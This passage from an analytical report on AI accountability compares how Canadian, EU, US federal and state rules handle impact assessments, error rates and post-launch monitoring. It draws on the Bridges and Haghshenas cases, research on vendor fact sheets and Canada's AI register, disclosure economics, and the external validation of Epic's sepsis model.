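The strongest controls apply before launch. Under the 2023 text, a Level III system needs approval from the deputy head (the department's top civil servant), and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers). After launch, the Secretariat oversees compliance. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure in the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate, though the 2024 draft left this section out. Neither text requires a department to suspend a system that misses its accuracy target.

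### The European Union

The EU AI Act divides the documentation work between the provider, or developer, and the deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with the Act. It must report the system's accuracy, both overall and for the groups the system is meant for, and include dated and signed test reports. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to regulators on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

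The file also contains a plan for post-market monitoring, which is the closest thing to a legal duty to do calibration sampling. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. Much of this data will have to come from deployers, since a company that sells hiring software doesn't normally see whom its customers hire.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that also changed Article 27, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

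Lawmakers also weakened the rules for the monitoring plan. Under the original Act, the European Commission had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template with a list of required elements. The amended text replaces this with guidance that includes a template, expected by 2 September 2027. Providers will have three months to use it before the first duties start. If the guidance omits sample sizes and thresholds, a provider could probably comply with a plan that contains neither.

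The Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could use an old credit model for years without these checks. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Breaches of the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fundamental rights impact assessment isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry this fine, so for most deployers the penalty for skipping it depends on national law.

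The amendment closes this gap for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can fine their operators for breaching any applicable part of the Act. It can also inspect premises, order access to a system, and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that an operator fails to comply. It has to publish its decisions on breaches, so outsiders may eventually learn about failures that they couldn't learn about from the confidential documentation.

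### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before launch, write an impact assessment, and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system.

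After launch, the agency has to monitor performance, with periodic human review where feasible. This monitoring should detect changes in the system, its data or its surroundings, which is close to a definition of drift. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. An agency that doesn't follow them has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. M-25-21 therefore has a clearer sanction than the Canadian directive, but the agency that wants the system also decides whether to grant the waiver.

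Each agency publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 inventories include the status of the impact assessment, testing and monitoring for high-impact systems, but readers can't tell from a status how often a system is wrong. In the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, published in January 2026, its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, listed the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify as already in use while the impact assessment and monitoring arrangements were still in progress. The entry doesn't prove a breach, because the April deadline had not yet passed.

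### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the broadest American law on impact assessments. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to write one every year, including the metrics they used to evaluate performance and a description of their monitoring after launch. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will never apply.

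Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

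Human review may help a person whom a system wrongly turned down more than any assessment would. But it is a poor substitute for a sample, because people who ask for a review differ from those who don't, and nobody appeals against a mistaken approval. If a business reverses 30% of contested decisions, its overall error rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

California's privacy agency still requires businesses to write a risk assessment if they use technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions. For systems already in use, they have until the end of 2027. From April 2028 they have to send the agency summary information and a statement that they completed the assessment, and the agency can demand the full document. The assessment covers the system's logic and limitations, but a business can complete it without measuring an error rate.

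A separate California regulation on employment discrimination gives employers a reason to test for bias anyway. Since October 2025, when a worker sues over an automated decision system, the court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, its results, and what the employer did in response. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years. Not testing doesn't in itself break any rule, but it weakens the employer's defence in court.

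California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models and mainly address catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

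Neither law requires developers to sample a model's ordinary outputs. Sampling would be of limited use against catastrophic risks, because a model could behave well in a million random conversations and still help one determined attacker. SB 53 makes a developer's documents more useful as evidence because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the developer follows its own framework. The more precise a published commitment is, the easier it is to prove that the developer broke it.

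### From a stated error rate to a consequence

Suppose the city that uses software to decide heating grants is in the EU, the software uses machine learning, and a private company supplies it. It is 2028 and the high-risk duties apply. A complete chain might look like this:

1. **Claim.** In the instructions for use, where the Act requires accuracy levels, the company states that at most 1% of the tool's decisions are wrong.
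2. **Threshold.** The monitoring plan sets an alarm at seven errors in a monthly sample of 300.
3. **Sample.** In March, reviewers find nine errors, or 3%. If the true rate were 1%, only about one month in 250 would have a result this bad.
4. **Notice.** The city informs the company. If it has reason to believe that the tool endangers applicants' fundamental rights, it also has to inform the regulator and suspend the tool.
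5. **Correction.** The company discovers that the city raised the income limit in February but the tool still applies the old one. It corrects the tool, and reviewers check a new sample.
6. **Repair.** The city reopens the wrong decisions.

The law supplies only some of these steps. The company chose the 1%, and the company and the city chose the sample size and the alarm. The fourth step requires judgement, because the Act doesn't specify how many wrongly refused heating grants amount to a risk to fundamental rights. The last step depends mostly on national benefits law.

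The last step is the hardest in practice. If the tool decided 10,000 applications in March, about 300 decisions were probably wrong (95% interval about 140 to 560), but the reviewers identified only nine. With good logs, the city can list everyone it refused whose income was between the old and new limits, and reopen those files. Without them, it has to reread thousands of applications or ask people to apply again, and those who have given up may not respond.

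The process can fail much earlier. No test could show that IRCC's forecast that its work permit tools would be "Very effective" was wrong, because the forecast contains no number. If the city had a 1% claim but no threshold, the company could call nine errors a bad month and wait for April's results, then May's. A regulator might disagree, but would have to argue about what was reasonable because the company had set no limit for itself.

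Without version numbers in the log, the city can't tell whether to keep an update or reverse it. Suppose the company introduced an update gradually during March, so that each version decided 150 of the sampled cases. If eight of the nine errors came from the old version, the update has probably fixed most of the problem, and suspending the tool now might only delay people's grants. If eight came from the new version, the city should return to the old one at once.

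Operators can also delete logs before anyone needs them. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A city that reviews its system once a year could therefore have lawfully deleted half of the year's records before the review. The AI Office has five years to act on a breach involving a system it supervises. It can order an operator to keep its data, but this only protects data the operator hasn't already deleted.

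A company can face legal action over a stated accuracy rate even without a law on AI. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. Under the settlement, Workado can't make such claims without reliable evidence, and it has to keep that evidence. The case was fairly simple because the company had published a number. A vague claim, such as calling the detector "leading", would have carried much less legal risk.

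### The missing bias check in *Bridges*

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a case in which a public body had an assessment but no adequate check. South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, objected that the cameras had probably scanned his face twice, once near the shops and once at a protest.

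The court ruled for him on three points. The rules left officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where they used the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to private life, and so had not properly addressed the risks to that right. The force had also breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect different groups. It had never tried to find out, itself or through independent verification, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex.

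The force had some figures from one set of deployments, in which the software produced 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, compared with 84 (82%) of the 102 alerts for women. A police witness reviewed the results and saw no sign of bias.

The figures can't settle the question either way because they cover only people who triggered an alert. The system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. If 75,000 of each had, the false alert rate would have been 0.17% for men and 0.11% for women. If 100,000 men and 50,000 women had, it would have been 0.12% for men and 0.17% for women, putting women at a disadvantage instead. The figures on ethnicity had the same gap.

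Deleting the scans protected people's privacy, and keeping them in order to protect people's rights would have weakened that protection. The force could instead have counted passers-by by group without storing their faces, or tested the software on volunteers. It could not get the answer from the manufacturer, which kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty. The court also did not accept that having an officer check each alert was enough.

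The force lost on this point because it had not made reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased, and the force would have lost even if a later test had found it fair. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban facial recognition, so the force could use it again once it had dealt with the defects.

A calibration sampling report that broke results down by group would be good evidence that a public body had made such enquiries. If the body promised a bias test in its impact assessment but never ran it, the assessment would probably count against it, because the promise would show that the body knew about the risk.

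### The proposed US rule on machine output

*Bridges* was about whether a public body could use a system at all. American judges have been considering when a party may use a system's output to prove something in court. Suppose the heating grant city were in the United States and sued a household for repayment, relying on the software's conclusion that the household had been ineligible. If an expert witness had reached that conclusion, federal courts would examine the expert's methods under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but the city might avoid that examination by submitting only a printout from the software.

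Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to the printout. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the party offering machine output would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts. A sampling report could help show that the methods are reliable, because judges often consider the known or potential error rate, a factor from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. To show that the methods were reliably applied to the household, the city would need to show that the software had the correct income figure and that the sampled version was the one that decided the case.

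The rule is not in force and will not be soon. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer, the committee discussed this feedback in May, and in June its parent committee decided not to move forward and sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Lexvisio (2026) reports that critics had called the draft overbroad and premature and warned that it would cause lengthy side disputes. The advisory committee scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

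Courts can still question machine output in the meantime. Rule 702 already applies if an expert relies on the output, and an older rule on authentication allows a party to show that a process or system "produces an accurate result". The delay mostly affects output offered without an expert. It may be worthwhile if it leads to a clearer line between complex software and ordinary instruments, such as thermometers, that shouldn't each require a hearing.

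Rule 707 would cover the output, not the impact assessment or the sampling report. In US courts, the hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom when a party offers them as proof of what they assert. But the rule doesn't apply to an opponent's own statements, so the household could use the city's report of nine errors in 300 against the city. To use a favourable report, the city would need an exception, such as the one for routine business records, and the household could argue that the city had written that report with a lawsuit in mind.

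### Proof about one decision

A completed AIA can prove that an organisation followed a process, and a sampling report can prove roughly how often a system was wrong, but neither is enough for a person who needs to prove that one particular refusal was wrong.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant who was refused a work permit objected to IRCC's use of Chinook, software that displays application data to officers in a spreadsheet. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and it judged whether that decision was reasonable on the record. Its answer did not depend on whether IRCC had used artificial intelligence. On this approach, the reasonableness of a refusal wouldn't depend on whether IRCC had completed an AIA or how good the AIA was.

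This seems right for a challenge to the outcome of one case. But it leaves a gap if the software affected what the officer noticed, because the record may not include the other files the officer saw, which the software sorted differently, or the reasons for the sorting. An applicant would then need the system's logs to show that the software played a part, and would first have to persuade the court to order their disclosure.

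An overall error rate can also be badly misleading about a single case. The strict version of the grant tool had a concurrence rate of 99%, but 50 of the 200 people it refused were eligible. On these figures alone, a refused applicant has a 25% chance of having been wrongly refused, but a judge who heard "99% accurate" would probably guess 1%. The relevant figure is the error rate among refusals or, better, among refusals for the same reason.

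Even that figure can't decide an individual case. If the software read a household's monthly income of €1,200 as €12,000, the refusal was wrong, however accurate the software is on average. To prove the error, the household needs the input the software used, the rule it applied, the version that was running and the original payslip. If similar refusals have a high error rate, a judge might order the city to hand over those records, or the city might reopen the file before the case goes to court.

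## How much do completed assessments disclose, and why not more?

IRCC's completed assessment for its work permit tools contains no error rate, but that is only one assessment. Researchers have since examined larger sets of documents and found much the same gap. Organisations usually explain what a system is for but seldom report how well it works.

### Vendors' fact sheets

Public agencies in the United States buy most of their AI systems from private companies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, formed in 2023 and has more than 600 public-sector members. It wrote a fact sheet for these companies to complete, with 23 open-ended questions, including which performance metrics the company uses and how well its system currently does on them. Companies must submit a sheet to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed sheets.

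*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 sheets that companies had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

| Topic | Result for the 39 fact sheets |
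|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one |
| Performance | 21 contained no results, and none got the top score |

Of the 21 sheets without results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The other 18 of the 39 sheets contained results, but none of the evaluations used a publicly available dataset. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't tell from this whether the test questions were easy or resembled the ones its own residents would ask. Another vendor answered the performance question with a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. That may be true and useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

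One vendor of a chatbot for office staff wrote that its system had shown high accuracy in internal tests and customer feedback, and its answer got the lowest score. Another reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but got only the middle score because it didn't describe its test. The first answer is vaguer but probably looks better in a quick comparison. The second gives buyers a target and a measured shortfall, so they can ask what the company is doing about it.

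The scores measure how much information a sheet contains, and the researchers did not test whether that information was true. They also had to decide which questions on the sheet matched which parts of the scale, so other researchers might score some sheets differently. These companies probably disclose more than the industry as a whole, since they chose to join a coalition that promotes disclosure.

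### The visitor-visa assessment and the applicants

Canada's impact assessment consists mostly of closed questions. In IRCC's assessment of its visitor-visa tool, Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. The tool scored Level II. IRCC rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the tool sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows the immigration rules. The department also reported bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but many of the documents behind these answers are not public.

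The researchers compared the form with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, which they collected in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specifically about visitor visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers closely read the posts on these three topics, which made up about 5% of the total, or roughly 160 posts.

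In one forum post, an officer had refused the writer's friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, partly because the friend's finances were "insufficient". The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The writer wanted to know whether that was too little, but nobody on the forum could know. In another discussion, applicants noted that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, though one person had received an answer after 270. Others wondered whether their nationality or an existing US visa would make a difference.

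Some of this information exists inside the government. Peer reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised the tool's decision-tree model for its transparency, and IRCC kept that type of model partly because more complex ones are harder to explain. But applicants never see the model, so they rely on each other's guesses. Das and colleagues warn that people who tailor their applications to such guesses may give officers more to check and lengthen delays for others.

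The posts don't prove that IRCC's rating was wrong. People who have waited a year have more reason to post than people who got a visa in a week, and the researchers don't treat the posts as representative. The tool also doesn't refuse applications, so an officer's brief refusal letter is not its output. A rise in applications may have caused the long waits, which could have been longer without the tool.

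As with the work permit tools, though, the low rating covers only the files the tool approves, while applicants care about the whole process, including the wait for files it does not approve. IRCC could report waiting times for those files before and after the launch. If the waits stayed the same or got shorter, the low rating would be much more convincing.

### Canada's register of AI systems

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first public register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. Of these, 24.4% don't specify what data the system uses. Most describe technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use the system, how they should check its output, or when they should distrust it.

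Departments were fairly open about uncertainty when a system was a pilot. For established systems, they tended to emphasise accuracy and reliability or to leave uncertainty out. People affected by the systems have more need to know about uncertainty in the established ones, because those are already in use. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search system flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

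The register also contains few completed impact assessments. The researchers cite a separate count, from a project at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools (about 12) had a public government assessment. The other 96% are not necessarily violations, because the federal directive covers only some automated systems. Many entries in the federal register are for translation, document search and similar office work, and about 86% of the systems are for government employees.

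Some omissions are reasonable because register entries are meant to be short. An entry could still link to the system's impact assessment and latest sampling report, if they exist. The register can also omit systems that outsiders know by name. Chinook, the spreadsheet software at issue in *Haghshenas*, does not appear under that name, and IRCC maintains that it isn't AI.

### Why the numbers stay inside the organisation

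Organisations often have more information than they publish. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited from 21 countries through an online panel. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 74% said it keeps records to monitor or improve performance. "Performance" could mean speed or accuracy, so these organisations may not all know their error rates. But the survey suggests that missing records are not the main reason for empty fields.

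Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues they worried that public records laws could let competitors read anything they write to a government agency. One vendor would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". The risk of helping competitors is a good reason to withhold the instructions a company gives its model, but a weaker reason to withhold an error rate. A competitor can't copy a product from its error rate, although it can mention the rate to customers.

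Precise statements also carry more legal risk than vague ones, as the case against Workado illustrates. A lawyer who reviews an impact assessment before publication therefore has reason to replace "wrongly refuses about 3% of applicants" with "may occasionally produce errors". In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to, for example for legal or contractual reasons.

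Some vendors don't have the information to disclose. Many build their products on another company's general-purpose model and can't see what data it was trained on. It isn't fair to blame them for leaving questions about that data blank, but they can still test the finished product on their customers' cases.

The format of the questions also affects how much an assessment discloses. Canada's closed questions let a department confirm that it has a process without describing the results, while the coalition's open questions let a vendor pick whichever figure sounds best. Neither of these usual formats requires the author to report how many cases it tested and how many the system got wrong.

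Buyers also give vendors little reason to do better. Some of the officials whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed wanted detailed technical information, but both officials and vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret it. One finance specialist in a small city wanted to hear only how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked. An error rate would answer part of that sensible request, but a vendor that hears it in a sales meeting will probably talk about time saved. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, so a vague answer passes as easily as a precise one. In the survey on record-keeping, only 11% of respondents said that anyone outside their organisation had queried or challenged its records.

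### Records of what is easy to record

An organisation can disclose only what it recorded, even if it wants to disclose everything. Chappidi and colleagues build on Philip Agre's 1990s concept of "capture". Before a computer can track an activity, somebody has to break it into units the computer can register, and the people involved then adapt to those units. For example, a company that wants its staff in the office may count their badge scans at the door. Some employees respond by scanning in and going home, so the company adds a minimum length of stay.

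The same thing can happen with records about an automated decision system. A log can easily show that an officer overrode the software, but not so easily that an officer had doubts, looked at the queue of waiting files and let the decision stand.

Record-keeping can also improve people's work. Of the respondents, 58% said it had changed their organisation, and most of these thought the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One said people had altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

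A single anecdote doesn't show how common such behaviour is, and the respondents were describing their own workplaces from memory. But even occasional tampering would be serious for a calibration sample, because if staff can edit files before reviewers draw them, the reviewers may assess edited versions instead of the originals. The organisation can prevent this by copying the case and the system's output at the moment of the decision and storing the copy where the staff under review can't change it.

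### Impacts that stand in for harms

An assessment can be complete and honest and still miss what happens to people. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues at Data & Society, 2021) explains this by distinguishing harms from impacts. A harm is something a person suffers, while an impact is a measurable substitute for harm that an organisation and its overseers agree to use in their decisions.

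Environmental assessments distinguish impacts from harms. Assessors estimate how much building a factory would raise the level of a pollutant in a river, compared with not building it. That increase is the impact. The harm is that people fall ill, and it takes chemists, doctors and other experts to connect the two. With the heating grant tool, a higher refusal rate for one group would be an impact, and spending the winter in an unheated flat would be the harm.

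Assessors need such substitutes because they can't track what happens to every applicant, but the organisation may improve the substitute without reducing the harm. For example, the city could equalise refusal rates between two groups by refusing more people in the better-off group, which would remove the measured difference without making anyone's flat warmer.

Metcalf and colleagues illustrate the gap with a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility wrote for the company in 2018. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the standard international list of human rights and noted, under the right to security, that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According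 to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis and used the word "genocide" only twice, both times when describing helpful things Facebook had done or could do.

The assessment was of some use. Facebook published it, which is unusual, and removed accounts belonging to Myanmar's military, including its commander-in-chief's. Public pressure contributed to the removals, so it is hard to tell how much the assessment added. Facebook had both commissioned the assessment and decided how to respond to it, so no outside body had the power to require anything further.

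Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to choose impacts that are as close as possible to the harms, with help from several kinds of experts and from the people affected. However, harms depend on personal circumstances and are harder to compare than standard measures. A city could report the usual error rate along with one or two figures that are closer to the harms, such as the number of weeks that wrongly refused households waited for their money.

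The same applies to calibration sampling reports, because a concurrence rate is also a substitute. Each wrong refusal counts as one error, whether the household had savings or a newborn baby.

### How organisations reshape a legal duty

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst (2021) predicts that private companies required by law to write impact assessments will use their discretion in ways that limit their liability and protect their profits. The law has to leave them some discretion because only they know their systems well enough to assess them.

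He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created diversity offices, policies and training. Judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, even when the structures had done little to make the workplace fairer. Managers also preferred talking about diversity, for which they could make a business case, to talking about discrimination.

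This can happen without anyone lying or intending harm. A manager who learns that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants will ask what it could cost the company. If the applicants never discover why they were rejected, it may cost very little. The company can then set up an ethics committee, mention the committee in the assessment and sincerely believe that it has dealt with bias.

Selbst writes about companies but notes that public agencies also reinterpret their duties to suit their main mission. This fits IRCC, which has millions of applications to process and mostly publishes figures on speed.

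Selbst's main remedy is to write specific minimum results into the law and let companies decide how to exceed them. A company can reinterpret "address the risk of bias" more easily than a maximum difference in error rates. Courts can also narrow a law with broad goals. The National Environmental Policy Act had ambitious environmental goals, but the Supreme Court treated it as a duty to follow a procedure, so an agency that properly studies the damage a project would do can still go ahead with it. Selbst acknowledges, however, that companies may do only what a precise rule requires and come to see the regulator as an opponent.

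### What incomplete documents are still good for

Selbst nevertheless defends impact assessments, which are meant to make developers think about social effects early and to give the public and lawmakers information for later policy. He expects the first purpose to be difficult to achieve in the short term, but the second doesn't need every company to comply fully. If enough companies record what they tried and what went wrong, lawmakers can learn which problems are common, and each further document from similar companies will add less.

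He also expects some companies to do more than the law requires, and others to copy them. In research he cites on the trucking industry, large, well-known firms were more likely to go beyond environmental rules than small firms under heavy competition. He admits that it is hard to tell how common such behaviour is.

The fact sheets partly support Selbst. Kuehnert and colleagues learned from 39 incomplete documents that most vendors either don't measure performance or don't report it, and a lawmaker could act on that finding. But Selbst's argument works best when different companies leave out different things, so that one document fills the gaps in another. When most companies leave out results such as error rates, lawmakers learn little more about performance from additional documents.

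Kuehnert and colleagues defend fact sheets differently, arguing that they can start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". This is almost worthless as evidence on its own, but it gives a city official good questions to ask, such as who reviews the output, how many cases they see and how often they disagree with the AI. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that had answered as well as it could, though imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

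This seems right for a city that has trained staff and hasn't signed the contract yet. The dialogue is less useful to the people on whom the city will use the system, since they aren't part of it and may never learn what the vendor said. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on fact sheets alone, and recommend combining the sheets with independent audits, pilots or tests.

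### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that voluntary disclosure should work without any of this. Suppose four companies offer the city software for deciding heating grant applications. Their tools decide 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of cases correctly. Each company knows its own figure, while the city knows the four figures but not which company each one belongs to.

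If all four stay silent, the city assumes that each tool has the average accuracy, 87.5%. The companies at 95% and 90% can improve on that by publishing their results. The city then knows that the two silent companies average 82.5%, so the one at 85% publishes too. Only the worst company stays silent, and the city can infer that its tool is 80% accurate. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail here. If it worked in practice, the 21 fact sheets without results would belong to the worst products on the market.

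The first is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing a result costs a company $c$, and each percentage point of accuracy that buyers believe in is worth $v$, a company with accuracy $q$ publishes only if

$$v\,(q - \bar{q}_{\text{silent}}) > c$$

where $\bar{q}_{\text{silent}}$ is the average accuracy that buyers expect from silent companies. Suppose a point is worth €10,000 and publishing costs €40,000 in legal advice and lost advantage. The company at 95% gains 7.5 points, or €75,000, so it publishes. The average of the others is now 85%, so the company at 90% gains €50,000 and publishes as well. The company at 85% would gain only €25,000 and stays silent, and the process stops. If publishing cost €80,000, not even the best company would want to go first, and silence would reveal nothing about quality.

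Buyers rarely know these costs, which makes silence harder to interpret. A small company may hide a good result because it fears a lawsuit, while a company with little to lose may publish a mediocre result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the cost can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically, so the chatbot vendor may not have made a mistake by publishing its 79.5% result.

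The argument also assumes that buyers notice when a company hasn't published. Suppose publishing is free and the two best companies have published, but some cities still assume that a silent company is average, while the rest mark it down. By publishing, the company at 85% gains 2.5 points with each city that marks down silent companies and loses 2.5 points with each city that doesn't. If fewer than half of the cities mark down silent companies, it does better by not publishing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports a similar pattern in food labelling, where producers of healthier food tend to use voluntary nutrition labels and the others often don't.

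However, poor understanding doesn't always reduce disclosure. In a model with costly disclosure, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that even a little noise in how people process information can change the outcome dramatically, and that full disclosure is one possible result. The theory therefore gives no simple prediction for a market where many buyers struggle to understand the answers.

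A third assumption is that published results are true, or at least that buyers can check them. Most of the fact sheets give buyers no way to check. If a company can choose an easy private test, a tool it reports at 90% may score 80% on the city's own applications. A careful competitor that publishes an accurate 85% then looks worse than both the careless company and the one that publishes nothing. Outsiders have tested some vendors' claims, but a buyer can't count on that.

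To disclose how well their systems work, companies must also know it themselves. A vendor that has never tested its product on real cases has no results to publish, and buyers can't distinguish it from one withholding a bad result. This can even discourage testing, because a company that hasn't measured performance can truthfully say it has no figures and has no poor result to hide.

Finally, unravelling requires that somebody can go elsewhere. A city can choose another vendor, but a person who wants to visit Canada can't apply to a competing immigration department. IRCC gets the same number of applicants whether it publishes a good concurrence rate or withholds a bad one, so unravelling never begins. Only parliament, the courts or the Treasury Board could penalize it for not disclosing.

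Not publishing a figure is still some evidence of a bad result, and it is stronger evidence when an organisation has clearly measured the figure and could publish it with little harm. Both seem true of IRCC's quality check on visitor visas, because an agreement rate would not reveal the tool's rules. The lack of a recent figure is therefore a modest reason for doubt. But no rule clearly requires IRCC to publish it, so habit could explain the omission about as well as a bad result could.

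Before signing a contract, a city can require every bidder to state how many real cases it tested, how many the system got wrong, who judged them and when. A company that leaves these fields blank then loses the contract, so the city doesn't need to work out whether the company had a bad result, withheld its results on legal advice or had no results.

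## What happens when outsiders check the reported performance?

When an organisation publishes an accuracy figure, outsiders can sometimes test it. In one of the best-known cases, university researchers found that a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse than its developer had reported. Other checks have been more favourable to the developer, and when the figures differ, the two sides have often measured different things.

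### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical record software to many large American hospitals. The software can include a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, so that staff can start treatment early. Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

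Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63. They also counted what would happen if the hospital set the alarm at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
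|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | **2,552** | **35,903** | **38,455** |

The alarm would have missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alarms would have been false.

Much of the gap probably comes from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores a patient had before sepsis began, because a warning is of little use afterwards. When they also counted scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. The model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as one of its inputs, so some of its late success came from doctors who had already recognised the illness. Epic had also defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team mainly used clinical criteria.

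Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals have to do before they use the model. This is a fair objection to the table, since a hospital could choose another threshold. It doesn't explain the AUC, which compares patients' scores with each other and is the same at every threshold. Retraining the model on local data could have changed the AUC, but then a new customer would have learned very little from Epic's published range.

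In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model depend less on antibiotic orders. These changes addressed the weaknesses the outside researchers had identified, although Epic had disputed their study.

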